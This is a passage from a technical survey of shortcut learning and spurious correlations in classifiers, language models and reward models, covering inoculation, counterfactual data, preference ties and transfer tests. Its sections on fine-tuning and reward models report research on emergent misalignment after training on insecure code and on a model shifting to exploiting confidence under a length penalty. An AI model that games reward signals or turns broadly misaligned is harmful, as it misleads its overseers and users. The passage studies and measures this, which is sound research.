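Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these explanations apart. They train a model on the original data and test it on both the original and the challenge test sets. They then fine-tune it on a small number of challenge examples, stopping when accuracy on original development data has not improved for five epochs, and repeat both tests. They distinguish three outcomes:

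- *The gap between the two test sets closes, and original accuracy stays high.* The original training data probably lacked variety.
- *Neither score changes.* The weakness probably lies in the model.
- *Original accuracy falls.* The challenge data conflict with the original data in some way, for example because they contain a cue that the original data lack.

The table shows results for five challenge sets based on MultiNLI. Both models, ESIM and a decomposable attention model, predate BERT.

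| Challenge set | Change to the sentence pairs | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Gap closes |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Gap closes |
| Spelling errors | Misspelt words | Little change |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Little change |
| Numerical reasoning | Pairs that turn on quantities | Gap closes, original accuracy falls |

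On the word-overlap and negation sets, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap after fine-tuning on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set. But every pair in the negation set ends with the same phrase, in both the fine-tuning and test data. A model could pass by learning to ignore that phrase while still treating *never* or *nobody* as a sign of contradiction. The result shows that the challenge was easy to overcome, which is what Liu and colleagues were testing, but it doesn't show that the model relied less on negation words in general.

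By contrast, fine-tuning helped ESIM little with spelling errors. Liu and colleagues built a version of ESIM that reads individual characters, in case the original failed only because it did not recognise misspelt words, but fine-tuning helped that version no more. The length-mismatch result is less informative, because ESIM's accuracy on that set before fine-tuning was only 2.5 points below its accuracy on the original test set.

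### New shortcuts in the challenge data

ESIM needed 100 examples to close the gap on numerical reasoning, and the other model needed 750. Neither is likely to have learned arithmetic from so few. The data suggests that they learned to predict labels from certain phrases instead. In 35% of the pairs, the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those pairs are labeled "neutral". A baseline with three such rules scores above 80%. The rules don't hold in MultiNLI, which would explain why accuracy there fell.

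The same thing probably happened with Adversarial SQuAD, a set of passages and reading-comprehension questions that Jia and Liang built in 2017. Models often find the answer by looking for a sentence worded like the question, so Jia and Liang added a distractor sentence to each passage with similar wording but the wrong answer. After fine-tuning on 400 of these examples, the BiDAF model closed more than 60% of the gap, but its score on ordinary SQuAD passages fell by 7%. The distractor is always the last sentence of the passage, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to use this pattern. Jia and Liang had already shown that models trained on the set can succeed by ignoring the last sentence, a rule that fails on ordinary passages whenever that sentence contains the answer.

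In Adversarial SQuAD, similarity to the question's wording is a poor guide to the answer, but the distractor always appears in the same position, so a model can identify it by position alone. Decorrelating one shortcut therefore does not guarantee that the new data is free of others. The problem is hard to detect by testing on the challenge set, because its test examples share the new shortcut.

Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, designed a test for this particular shortcut. They shuffled the sentences of each passage in Adversarial SQuAD so that the distractor could be anywhere. A model that had merely learned to skip the last sentence should do worse on the shuffled version. (Shuffling can also make a passage harder to follow, so a drop would need comparing with the effect of shuffling ordinary passages.)

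Chen and Tanrikulu also changed how to choose the examples for inoculation. Their small ELECTRA model gave the exact answer to 78% of ordinary SQuAD questions and 62.7% of the 1,787 questions in the challenge set. Its accuracy was about 45% on the 728 challenge examples they classed as distracting and 75% on the rest. Random selection therefore picks many questions that don't test the model's weakness with distractors. Instead, they trained the model on the challenge set for five epochs and recorded how closely its answer to each question matched the correct one. They then selected the 100 to 700 examples on which this score varied most between epochs, many of which contained distractors.

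They report that this selection raised accuracy on the challenge set faster than random selection did, and reduced accuracy less on other question-answering data. But part of the gain may be memorisation, since they measured it on the full challenge set, which presumably includes the examples they fine-tuned on. With 700 fine-tuning examples, the overlap would be 39% of the test set.

### How many counterexamples a pretrained model needs

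A hundred counterexamples were enough for some of these challenges, while hundreds more did not help with others. Lovering and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that the number needed depends on how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain against the shortcut and how easily each feature can be extracted from the pretrained network.

The experiments used data in which a target feature determines the label and a spurious feature usually accompanies it. They varied the share of counterexamples, which have the spurious feature without the target feature and are the only examples that distinguish the two. They measured how easily each feature could be extracted in bits, using the same kind of probe as Mendelson and Belinkov, where fewer bits mean easier extraction. Across artificial sequences and English sentences, models needed fewer counterexamples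 when the target feature was easy to extract relative to the spurious one.

Suppose the label is whether a sentence is grammatical, and most of the ungrammatical sentences contain the word *often*. A network can easily detect a single word, but checking whether a verb agrees with its subject may be harder. If pretraining has already made agreement easy to read from the representations, a few grammatical sentences with *often* may be enough to teach the network to rely on agreement instead. Otherwise the network needs many more. This resembles LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem, in which a network relies on a shortcut because the shortcut has a head start and exceptions to it are too rare.

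Tu and colleagues (2020) studied counterexamples that are already in the training data in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. Pretrained models such as BERT do better than models trained from scratch on HANS, the word-overlap test set. Tu and colleagues found that this advantage came from generalising better from the small number of MultiNLI pairs with high overlap and no entailment. When such pairs were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. Training on related tasks at the same time helped, mainly because it improved generalisation from the same minority examples.

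Pretraining therefore cannot replace counterexamples, because even a model with good features needs some training examples in which the shortcut fails. If pretraining has not produced those features, the model may gain little from such examples.

The second case may explain a failure that Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) found with RoBERTa-large in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a table of facts taken from Wikipedia, such as an album's length and release date. It reached 74.9% on the standard test set, but a model that saw only the statement reached 60.5%, so many of the labels can be predicted from the statements' wording. The team made controlled edits to statements and tables, including edits that should reverse the answer, and tried to inoculate the model with edited examples. This did not correct the failures, and it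 lowered overall performance. The information needed to find the right row of a table may be much harder to extract from RoBERTa's representations than the style of a sentence, though the experiment did not measure extractability.

### Counterfactually augmented data

Challenge sets usually apply one mechanical change to many examples. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to edit examples individually. The editors had to change a text just enough to reverse its label while keeping it coherent. An invented film review shows the idea:

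- *Positive:* "A slow western set in Utah, with superb acting."
- *Negative:* "A slow western set in Utah, with wooden acting."

Every word that the editor leaves alone now occurs once with each label. If most reviews of westerns in the original data were positive, the word "western" would predict a positive label there, but not in the combined original and edited reviews. The main attraction of the method is that the editor doesn't need to know that "western" was a shortcut. Kaushik and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the original texts did poorly on the edited ones and vice versa, while classifiers trained on both did well on both.

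A problem with minimal edits is that they decorrelate every feature they leave unchanged from the label, whether it is spurious or core. For example, "slow" is a reasonable sign of a negative review, but if the edit leaves it in place, it occurs once with each label.

The arithmetic of the two-feature example makes this precise. Suppose there are two core features, a for the acting and b for the pace, and each matches the label in 90% of original reviews, independently of the other. Editors reverse the label by reversing a and leave b alone. In the edited copies, a still matches the new label 90% of the time, but b matches it only 10% of the time. Over originals and copies together, b matches in 50% of cases, so its optimal weight is

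w_b = ln(0.5/0.5) = 0

while the weight on a stays at ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. On the original kind of review, the classifier loses nothing, since it gets 90% right either way. Now suppose it has to judge reviews of another kind, in which a matches the label only 60% of the time and b still matches 90% of the time. A classifier that gives both features equal weight and guesses when they disagree gets 75% right. The one trained on augmented data gets 60%.

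Joshi and He (2022) studied counterfactual edits with a toy model and two crowdsourced datasets in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They found that the features editors change are robust, but that training on the edits can keep a model from learning the robust features editors leave alone. Editing can also strengthen a spurious correlation. For example, editors may turn an entailment into a contradiction by inserting "not", and enough such edits would make negation words even more predictive of contradiction.

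The results on other kinds of data are mixed, as this account would predict. Kaushik and colleagues found that models trained on augmented film reviews usually did better on reviews and posts from Amazon, Yelp and Twitter than models trained on the same amount of original data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found no such benefit for sentence pairs from SNLI, and in some of their tests augmentation made models less robust. The difference may arise because a small set of words expresses much of the sentiment in a review, so the edits cover most of the relevant words, whereas entailment can depend on almost anything in a sentence.

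### Finding shortcuts with a language model

Inoculation and group balancing both require someone to identify the shortcut first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses large language models to find it, though the classifiers it corrects are still BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. *UNMASK* then keeps the patterns that pass statistical tests for predicting a label in two separate parts of the data.

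A classifier may not use every pattern that predicts the label in the data. To test whether it uses a given pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava have GPT-4o edit texts to remove the pattern without changing the label, then measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. Kaushik's edits instead change the label and leave possible shortcuts in place. In an audit of 100 accepted edits from Ravuru and Srivastava, 94 preserved the label. Removing one pattern usually removes others that occur with it, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each one contributes.

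Of ten patterns in MultiNLI, mostly forms of word overlap and negation, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of *always* or *every* in the first sentence and *never* or *no* in the second, although that pattern raises the odds of contradiction tenfold. A combination of words across two sentences is presumably harder to extract than a single word, so this result fits the idea that evidence alone doesn't determine what a model learns.

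The two models also differed on HANS after standard training, where BERT scored about 52% and RoBERTa about 74%. Both models trained on the same data with the same few counterexamples, so the difference is consistent with Tu and colleagues' explanation. But better pretraining did not help on CivilComments, where RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was three points lower than BERT's.

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the programs on the training data and used the outputs as group labels to correct the classifiers. The table shows worst-group accuracy on CivilComments over 16 groups, with means and standard deviations from three runs.

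| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.0 ± 1.3% | 55.7 ± 0.7% |
| DFR | 71.8 ± 1.9% | 72.1 ± 0.3% |
| All layers fine-tuned on balanced groups | 67.0 ± 2.7% | 71.8 ± 1.7% |
| Product of experts | 66.0 ± 1.0% | 64.9 ± 1.6% |

DFR scored about the same with these automatic groups as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported with human labels, although it is unclear whether the two papers score groups the same way. The programs recovered six of the eight identities that define the benchmark's groups. A simpler search for single words that predict toxicity found only insults, and DFR reached 64.8 ± 6.9% with groups based on those words.

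The ranking of methods reversed on MultiNLI. Retraining only the last layer lowered BERT's accuracy on the standard test by 3.4 points and did not make it more robust. The best result on HANS, 65.0 ± 4.4% for BERT, came from a weighted *product of experts*. This method trains a small model on the shortcuts alone and multiplies its predictions by the main model's during training. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples whose labels the small model does not predict confidently. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer on frozen features cannot reweight syntactic patterns that are spread across three labels. If so, MultiNLI, unlike CivilComments, needs a method that changes the features.

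The product-of-experts results also show why a single accuracy figure can mislead. For all eight identities in CivilComments, the version based on UNMASK's patterns classified harmless comments more accurately than the version based on single words, but toxic comments less accurately. It had apparently weakened the link between identity and toxicity, but it also missed more of the abuse aimed at those groups.

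### Correlations that the fine-tuning data introduce

The problem takes another form in large language models, because developers often fine-tune them on narrow datasets in which every example shares some incidental property. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. The training examples demonstrated the task but also shared a malicious style. The broad effect did not appear when they presented the same kind of insecure code as educational material.

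Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to prevent such effects without changing the data or labelling the unwanted property. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model twice. After the first run, it takes the largest component of the change to each weight matrix, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and assumes that this component carries the spurious property. It then restores the original model and fine-tunes it again, removing that direction from every gradient g:

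g ← g − ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩ u₁v₁ᵀ

The model keeps whatever its original weights encoded along this direction, but fine-tuning cannot add to it (apart from small leaks through the optimiser).

The paper proves that the largest component approximates the spurious direction, assuming that the spurious property pushes the weights the same way in every example, the task consists of many different skills, and the spurious push is much stronger than the task's average push. These assumptions fit a style that runs through a whole dataset better than a cue that appears in some examples. Spectral truncation instead keeps the largest components, on the assumption that the shortcut comes from the smaller ones. The two methods' assumptions cannot both hold for the same dataset, but they may hold for different kinds of spurious feature.

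Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three datasets. The first experiment used a 32-billion-parameter coding model and the other two used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect measured | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers, incoherent ones removed | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers, incoherent ones removed | 2.7% | 0.5% |
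| Right-leaning posts on personal finance | Probability of right-leaning answers on other topics | 0.473 | 0.397 |

In the first experiment, the model still wrote insecure code in 92.3% of test cases with GRASP, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, so GRASP separated the task from its side effect almost completely. Removing a direction found with labelled examples worked less well. Misalignment fell to 0.6% after one epoch but rose to 3.3% after two, which suggests that training can build the same behaviour along other directions. With GRASP, misalignment did not return over three epochs.

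The absolute effects are small, however. Each misalignment rate comes from 800 answers to eight questions, so the fall from 2.7% to 0.5% in the medical experiment amounts to fewer than 20 answers. In the political experiment, the original model's probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336, so GRASP removed a little over half of the shift.

The political experiment could also have included a direct comparison with decorrelated data. Its training set contained 2,385 right-leaning and 1,022 neutral documents, chosen from 16,358 that GPT-4o had classified by political slant. Fine-tuning on a balanced selection from the same documents would show whether changing the gradients works as well as changing the data, but all the reported comparisons use the skewed set.

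### Reward models and preference data

Developers also train language models on human preferences. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns from many such pairs to score responses. Those scores then guide the training of another model. Length and formatting can act as shortcuts for the reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of 2,500 pairs from a widely used preference dataset. When only one response used a list or similar structure, people had preferred it 65.5% of the time.

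To measure reliance on spurious features, researchers had a language model rewrite responses to be longer, more structured, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer. They then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs of responses per feature. The reward models were built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and had 2 to 27 billion parameters. On average, the models' choices differed from the majority vote on 39.4% of pairs.

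They then fine-tuned reward models on new pairs that kept the preferred response but had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected one to exaggerate one of the five features. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

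The response with the exaggerated feature always loses in these pairs, so the data are not decorrelated. A reward model fits them best by penalising the feature rather than ignoring it. This helps when the model initially overrates the feature, as with jargon and vagueness. For structure, however, the models already chose the rewritten response about as often as people did, and for flattery they chose it less often than people did, so the extra penalty overcorrected them. Bharadwaj and colleagues give the same explanation.

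#### Ties as decorrelated data

A pair of equally good responses that differ in length gives a more neutral signal. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a version of this idea, pairing two answers to one question with an unrelated question and labelling the result a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so if the reward model still scores the one with bullet points higher, training can correct this error.

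Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse ties for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In their definition, the two responses in a tie have the same core features and different spurious features, and each wins half the time. If m is the difference between the model's implicit rewards for the two responses, the average loss on a tie is

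ℓ = −½[ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

The loss is lowest when m = 0. Its gradient for the spurious weights is (β/2)·tanh(m/2)·d, where d is the difference in spurious features between the two responses and β is DPO's scaling constant. A tied pair therefore has no effect on these weights if the model already scores both responses equally, and the gradient grows with the size of the model's mistaken preference.

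Balancing length across ordinary preference pairs does not do the same thing. For small weights, the best weights in this linear model are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the average difference between preferred and rejected responses and Σ contains the average products of those differences. Take an invented dataset in which preferred responses are on average no longer than rejected ones, but larger advantages in quality tend to go with greater length:

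μ = (1, 0) and Σ = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1], so Σ⁻¹μ = (1.33, −0.67)

The model learns to penalise length even though length has no average advantage. Ties add only to the last entry of Σ, because their quality difference is zero. If ties raise that entry from 1 to 4, the weights become (1.07, −0.13). Ties therefore shrink the weight on length towards zero, whether it was positive or negative.

Moya and colleagues also ask which ties to use when training on all of them would cost too much. Their theory implies choosing those with the largest |m|. A developer can find these by running the model, without knowing which features are spurious. They report that ties selected this way reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger random set did, in linear models, neural networks and language models. The result depends on the tied responses being equal in quality. They create ties by altering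 the spurious features of a preferred response, such as its length. If the longer version is also slightly clearer, training on the tie also teaches the model to give clarity less weight.

#### Other shortcuts that remain

Pairs meant to be neutral about length may still differ in confidence, tone or formatting, and length itself can still predict the label. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their search for patterns to RewardBench 2, a later test set for reward models, and found that length doubled the odds of a label in its ties section. They did not test whether any reward model uses that pattern.

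Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show what can happen when a correction targets only one feature, although they used a penalty rather than decorrelated data. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and subtracted an amount proportional to length from each response's reward. Under the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Neither change occurred without the penalty, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same.

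Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training had shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence, which reward models also tend to score highly. A more direct explanation may be that training for brevity removes qualifications, which are often the easiest words to cut from an answer, and it may remove useful reasoning as well. Training on ties that differ in length would help to separate the two explanations, because ties remove the reward for length without rewarding brevity.

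## Transfer tests: what the correction does on other distributions

Most of the test data so far have resembled the retraining data, apart from how often the shortcut matches the label. Deployment can bring other changes. For a network corrected on Waterbirds, there are four kinds of test:

- *The same shortcut in new proportions.* The backgrounds are still photographs of land and water, but they match the birds more or less often.
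- *The same shortcut in new forms.* The lake is a painting, or there is no background at all.
- *A different shortcut.* A watermark also predicts the type of bird.
- *An unrelated shift.* The photographs are blurred, or they are drawings.

### The same shortcut in new proportions

The standard benchmarks are transfer tests. Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on how common each group is, but average accuracy in deployment does, so a correction can raise or lower average accuracy depending on how often the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

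The group accuracies that Le and colleagues measured on Waterbirds allow a rough estimate of the break-even point. With the class proportions of the training set, deep feature reweighting (DFR) lowered accuracy on matching backgrounds from 98.9% to 95.5% and raised it on mismatched ones from 83.3% to 91.6%. If a share m of the deployment images have mismatched backgrounds, average accuracy changes by

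8.3m − 3.4(1 − m) points

This is positive only when m is above about 29%. At the 5% found in the training set, DFR costs nearly three points. (In the two-feature example, the break-even point is 10%.)

Removing a shortcut lowers accuracy when the shortcut still predicts the label at deployment and the core feature alone does not fully determine it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives an extreme case. Alavi added four artificial shortcuts, including a coloured border and a tint, to small photographs of cats and dogs. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. A standard network scored 99.2% on similar test images, but a network can reach only about 73% from the animals alone.

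The loss of accuracy also appears in natural images. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted new last layers for ImageNet-9, a subset with nine broad classes. A layer fitted to 45,000 ordinary images scored 86% on Mixed-Rand test images, which show objects on random backgrounds. Retraining on Mixed-Rand images raised that score significantly. Retraining on half ordinary and half Mixed-Rand images lowered accuracy on ordinary images only slightly. The team attributes this drop to the fact that backgrounds help to identify objects in ordinary photographs.

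### The same shortcut in new forms

The layers retrained on random backgrounds also did better when the background was plain black or a painting, neither of which was in the retraining data. They had apparently learned something more general than to ignore particular scenes.

However, part of the gain may come from the new layer adapting to cutting and pasting, since both test sets consist of cut-out objects, like the Mixed-Rand images. The pasted patches in the ISIC skin images raise the same problem. Retraining on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class would control for this.

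Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar experiment with texture. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to identify objects by texture rather than shape. Stylized ImageNet contains the same photographs redrawn in the style of paintings, which keeps the shapes but makes the textures uninformative. To measure *shape bias*, researchers show a network images in which shape and texture indicate different classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and record how often it classifies them by shape.

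The table also gives accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs. All the networks are ResNet-50s.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
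| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |
| Both, then fine-tuned on ordinary images | 20.5% | 76.8% | 25.6% | 42.3% |
| Ordinary images, last layer retrained on stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Ordinary images, last layer retrained on both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |

Retraining the last layer on stylised images raised shape bias by 12.6 points, about a fifth of the increase from training the whole network on the same images, and cut ImageNet accuracy by 11 points. Retraining the last layer therefore could not remove most of the texture preference. Adding ordinary images to the retraining data kept ImageNet accuracy at 74.5% and still raised shape bias to 30.6%, close to the 34.7% from training the whole network on the same mixture. Texture still predicts the label in half of that mixture, so using texture helps reduce the training loss even when the whole network is trained.

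Fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet easily restored the preference for texture in the network trained on the mixture. Its shape bias fell to 20.5%, slightly below that of a network never trained on stylised images. But the fine-tuned network was still more accurate than that network on all three accuracy tests. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that it had kept good shape features while its last layer gave more weight to texture.

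### A different shortcut

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested how correcting a model's reliance on one shortcut affects its reliance on another. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car and another object onto a background. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (an alley or a forest road, for example) and the extra object (a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the label in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both mismatch the label in only 0.25% of them.

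The table gives the difference, in percentage points, that Li and colleagues report between accuracy on each kind of mismatched image and average accuracy. The average weights each group by its share of the training set. The network is a ResNet-50, and "subsampling" means removing examples until the groups are the same size.

| Correction | Shortcut labels used | Average accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
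|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| DFR | Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| DFR | Object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| DFR | Both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
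| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

All six corrections for a single shortcut widened the gap for the other one. DFR increased it to 1.2–1.3 times its original size, while subsampling with object labels made the background gap almost four times as large. DFR did the least harm but also corrected the labelled shortcut least. Part of the harm from subsampling may come from lost data, since balancing one shortcut leaves only about a tenth of the training images. *ExMap* (2024) also found that DFR aimed at one UrbanCars shortcut increased reliance on the other.

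Methods that infer the groups from a network's early errors had the same problem. The standard network's predictions mostly followed the background after one epoch, but by the second epoch they followed the object about as often as the background. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), one of these methods, more than doubled the object gap when it used the network from the first epoch. When it used the network from the second epoch, it reduced the object gap but made the background gap 1.4 times as large.

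#### Why the second gap widens

Alavi derives the widening from a linear model in which the weight on the second shortcut stays the same, so the table does not show that the networks gave that shortcut more weight. This model's score sums the contributions of the core feature and each shortcut, so a shortcut that matches the label can compensate for one that conflicts with it.

We can see this by adding a second shortcut, an object, to the two-feature example. The object is right 90% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.20. The core feature also has a weight of 2.20, and the background has a weight of 2.94. The table shows the score for the correct label when the core feature is right. The prediction is correct if the score is positive.

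| Misleading shortcut | Original score | After decorrelating the object |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 2.20 − 2.94 + 2.20 = 1.46 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74 |
| Object | 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.20 = 2.94 | 2.20 + 2.94 = 5.14 |
| Both | 2.20 − 2.94 − 2.20 = −2.94 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74 |

The correction makes the model fail when only the background misleads. Changing the background shifts the score as much as before, but it now changes the predicted label more often because the object no longer counteracts it. Accuracy on images where both shortcuts mislead can't fall, because the correction raises their score. More generally, Alavi proves that decorrelating additional shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, although it can lower accuracy in other groups. This matches the UrbanCars results, where every correction in the table raised accuracy on images where both shortcuts mislead.

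Alavi found mostly the same with deep networks. He added a watermark to a version of Waterbirds and fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on images in which he had randomised the background, the watermark, or both. Randomising only the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and randomising only the watermark lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with only the background randomised, to 85.8% with only the watermark randomised, and to 98.2% with both randomised.

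In another experiment, Alavi tested directly whether a correction transfers by adding eight shortcuts to the cat and dog photographs and randomising four of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading, so the network had not learned to ignore shortcuts in general. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Alavi used AI tools to draft the proofs, but simulations of the linear model agreed closely with the theorems.

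#### Natural images and later results

The evidence from natural images is weaker. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and Li and colleagues found that adding a similar watermark to every validation image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then retrained the last layer on images with altered watermarks, textures or backgrounds.

Altering textures reduced the network's drop on stylised images from 69.4 to 64.0 points but seemed to increase its use of the watermark. Adding the watermark to carton photographs raised accuracy on that class by 36 points, up from 30. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference amounts to three photographs. The background gap grew by only half a point. These results are compatible with a trade-off between shortcuts but don't establish one.

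Li and colleagues' remedy, *last layer ensemble*, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image. Another classifier estimates which alteration a test image most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the method reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. It needs no labels for individual images, but developers must know the shortcuts and be able to alter them.

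Later methods did well on UrbanCars without information about the shortcuts. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a worst-group accuracy of 71.6%, and *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 80.0 ± 2.8%, compared with 28.4% for standard training. Worst-group accuracy can rise while one of the single-shortcut gaps widens, so we can't tell from these figures whether either method widened a gap.

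Results for DFR itself also vary widely. Li and colleagues' figures imply an accuracy of 44.5% when both shortcuts mislead, even though they used labels for both. Alavi reports a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%. The retraining data may explain the difference. UrbanCars' validation set is balanced, but a balanced sample from the training set can contain very few images because the rarest groups are so small. Li and colleagues list DFR as using shortcut labels from the training set, which suggests they retrained on such a sample.

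There may also be shortcuts that nobody has identified. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual tests only confirm that a network avoids known shortcuts, not that it uses meaningful features.

### Unrelated shifts

In the ImageNet-9 experiment, correcting for backgrounds improved accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R only slightly, and only when Kirichenko and colleagues used all 45,000 retraining images. They point out that ImageNet-R differs from ordinary photographs mainly in ways other than background.

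The texture experiment gave a larger gain on ImageNet-R, 3.4 points with the mixed retraining data, but that test is closer to what the retraining corrects, since a drawing of a dog has the dog's shape without its fur. On corrupted photographs, retraining the last layer on the mixed data added 0.9 points, while training the whole network on it added 5.9. Retraining on stylised images alone lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Transfer is also uneven in language, where counterfactual edits helped on reviews from other websites but not on other sentence pairs.

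Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested the standard corrections against a wider range of shifts. Their framework describes an input x by its core features, x_core, and an attribute a, such as the background. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label y is

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] · P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which the framework assumes stays the same. The other two can change between training and deployment, which leads to four basic types of shift:

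- *Spurious correlation:* the attribute predicts the label in training but not at test time.
- *Attribute imbalance:* some values of the attribute are rare in training.
- *Class imbalance:* some labels are rare in training.
- *Attribute generalisation:* some values of the attribute never occur in training.

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. The methods consistently improved on standard training for spurious correlations and class imbalance, but gave little or no benefit for the other two types of shift. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) suggests this is because attributes that don't predict the label have less visible effects in a network's final layers, so methods that work through those layers have less to correct.

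Yang and colleagues classify MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance and CivilComments as a case of both attribute and class imbalance, although both benchmarks are usually associated with spurious correlations. This agrees with the ablations, in which balancing the classes produced most of the gain on CivilComments. It also helps explain why corrections that work well on Waterbirds help less on MultiNLI.

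They also found that raising worst-group accuracy can lower precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. For example, a screening test that misses fewer sick patients in a neglected group may also flag more healthy patients as sick.

### How much of the network to retrain

The best choice of layers to retrain also depends on the shift. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared training the whole network with fitting only a new last layer. Across ten datasets, training the whole network increased accuracy by an average of about two percentage points on data like the training set but reduced it by about seven on data from other distributions, relative to fitting only the last layer.

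They trace the loss to the early stage of fine-tuning, when the new last layer is still random. Its errors change how the layers below it represent inputs, mainly those similar to the training examples. For other inputs, the features stay closer to their old values, but the last layer adapts to the new ones, so it is poorly matched to the features it receives on unfamiliar data.

One remedy is to fit the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. The last layer's errors are already small when full fine-tuning begins, so the features change less. The two-stage method was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning by about one percentage point on the fine-tuning distribution and ten on other distributions.

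But preserving pretrained features is useful only if they are good, because a procedure that protects useful features from distortion may also protect a shortcut. When Lubana and colleagues tried the same two-stage procedure in the planted-box experiments, the network still relied heavily on the box.

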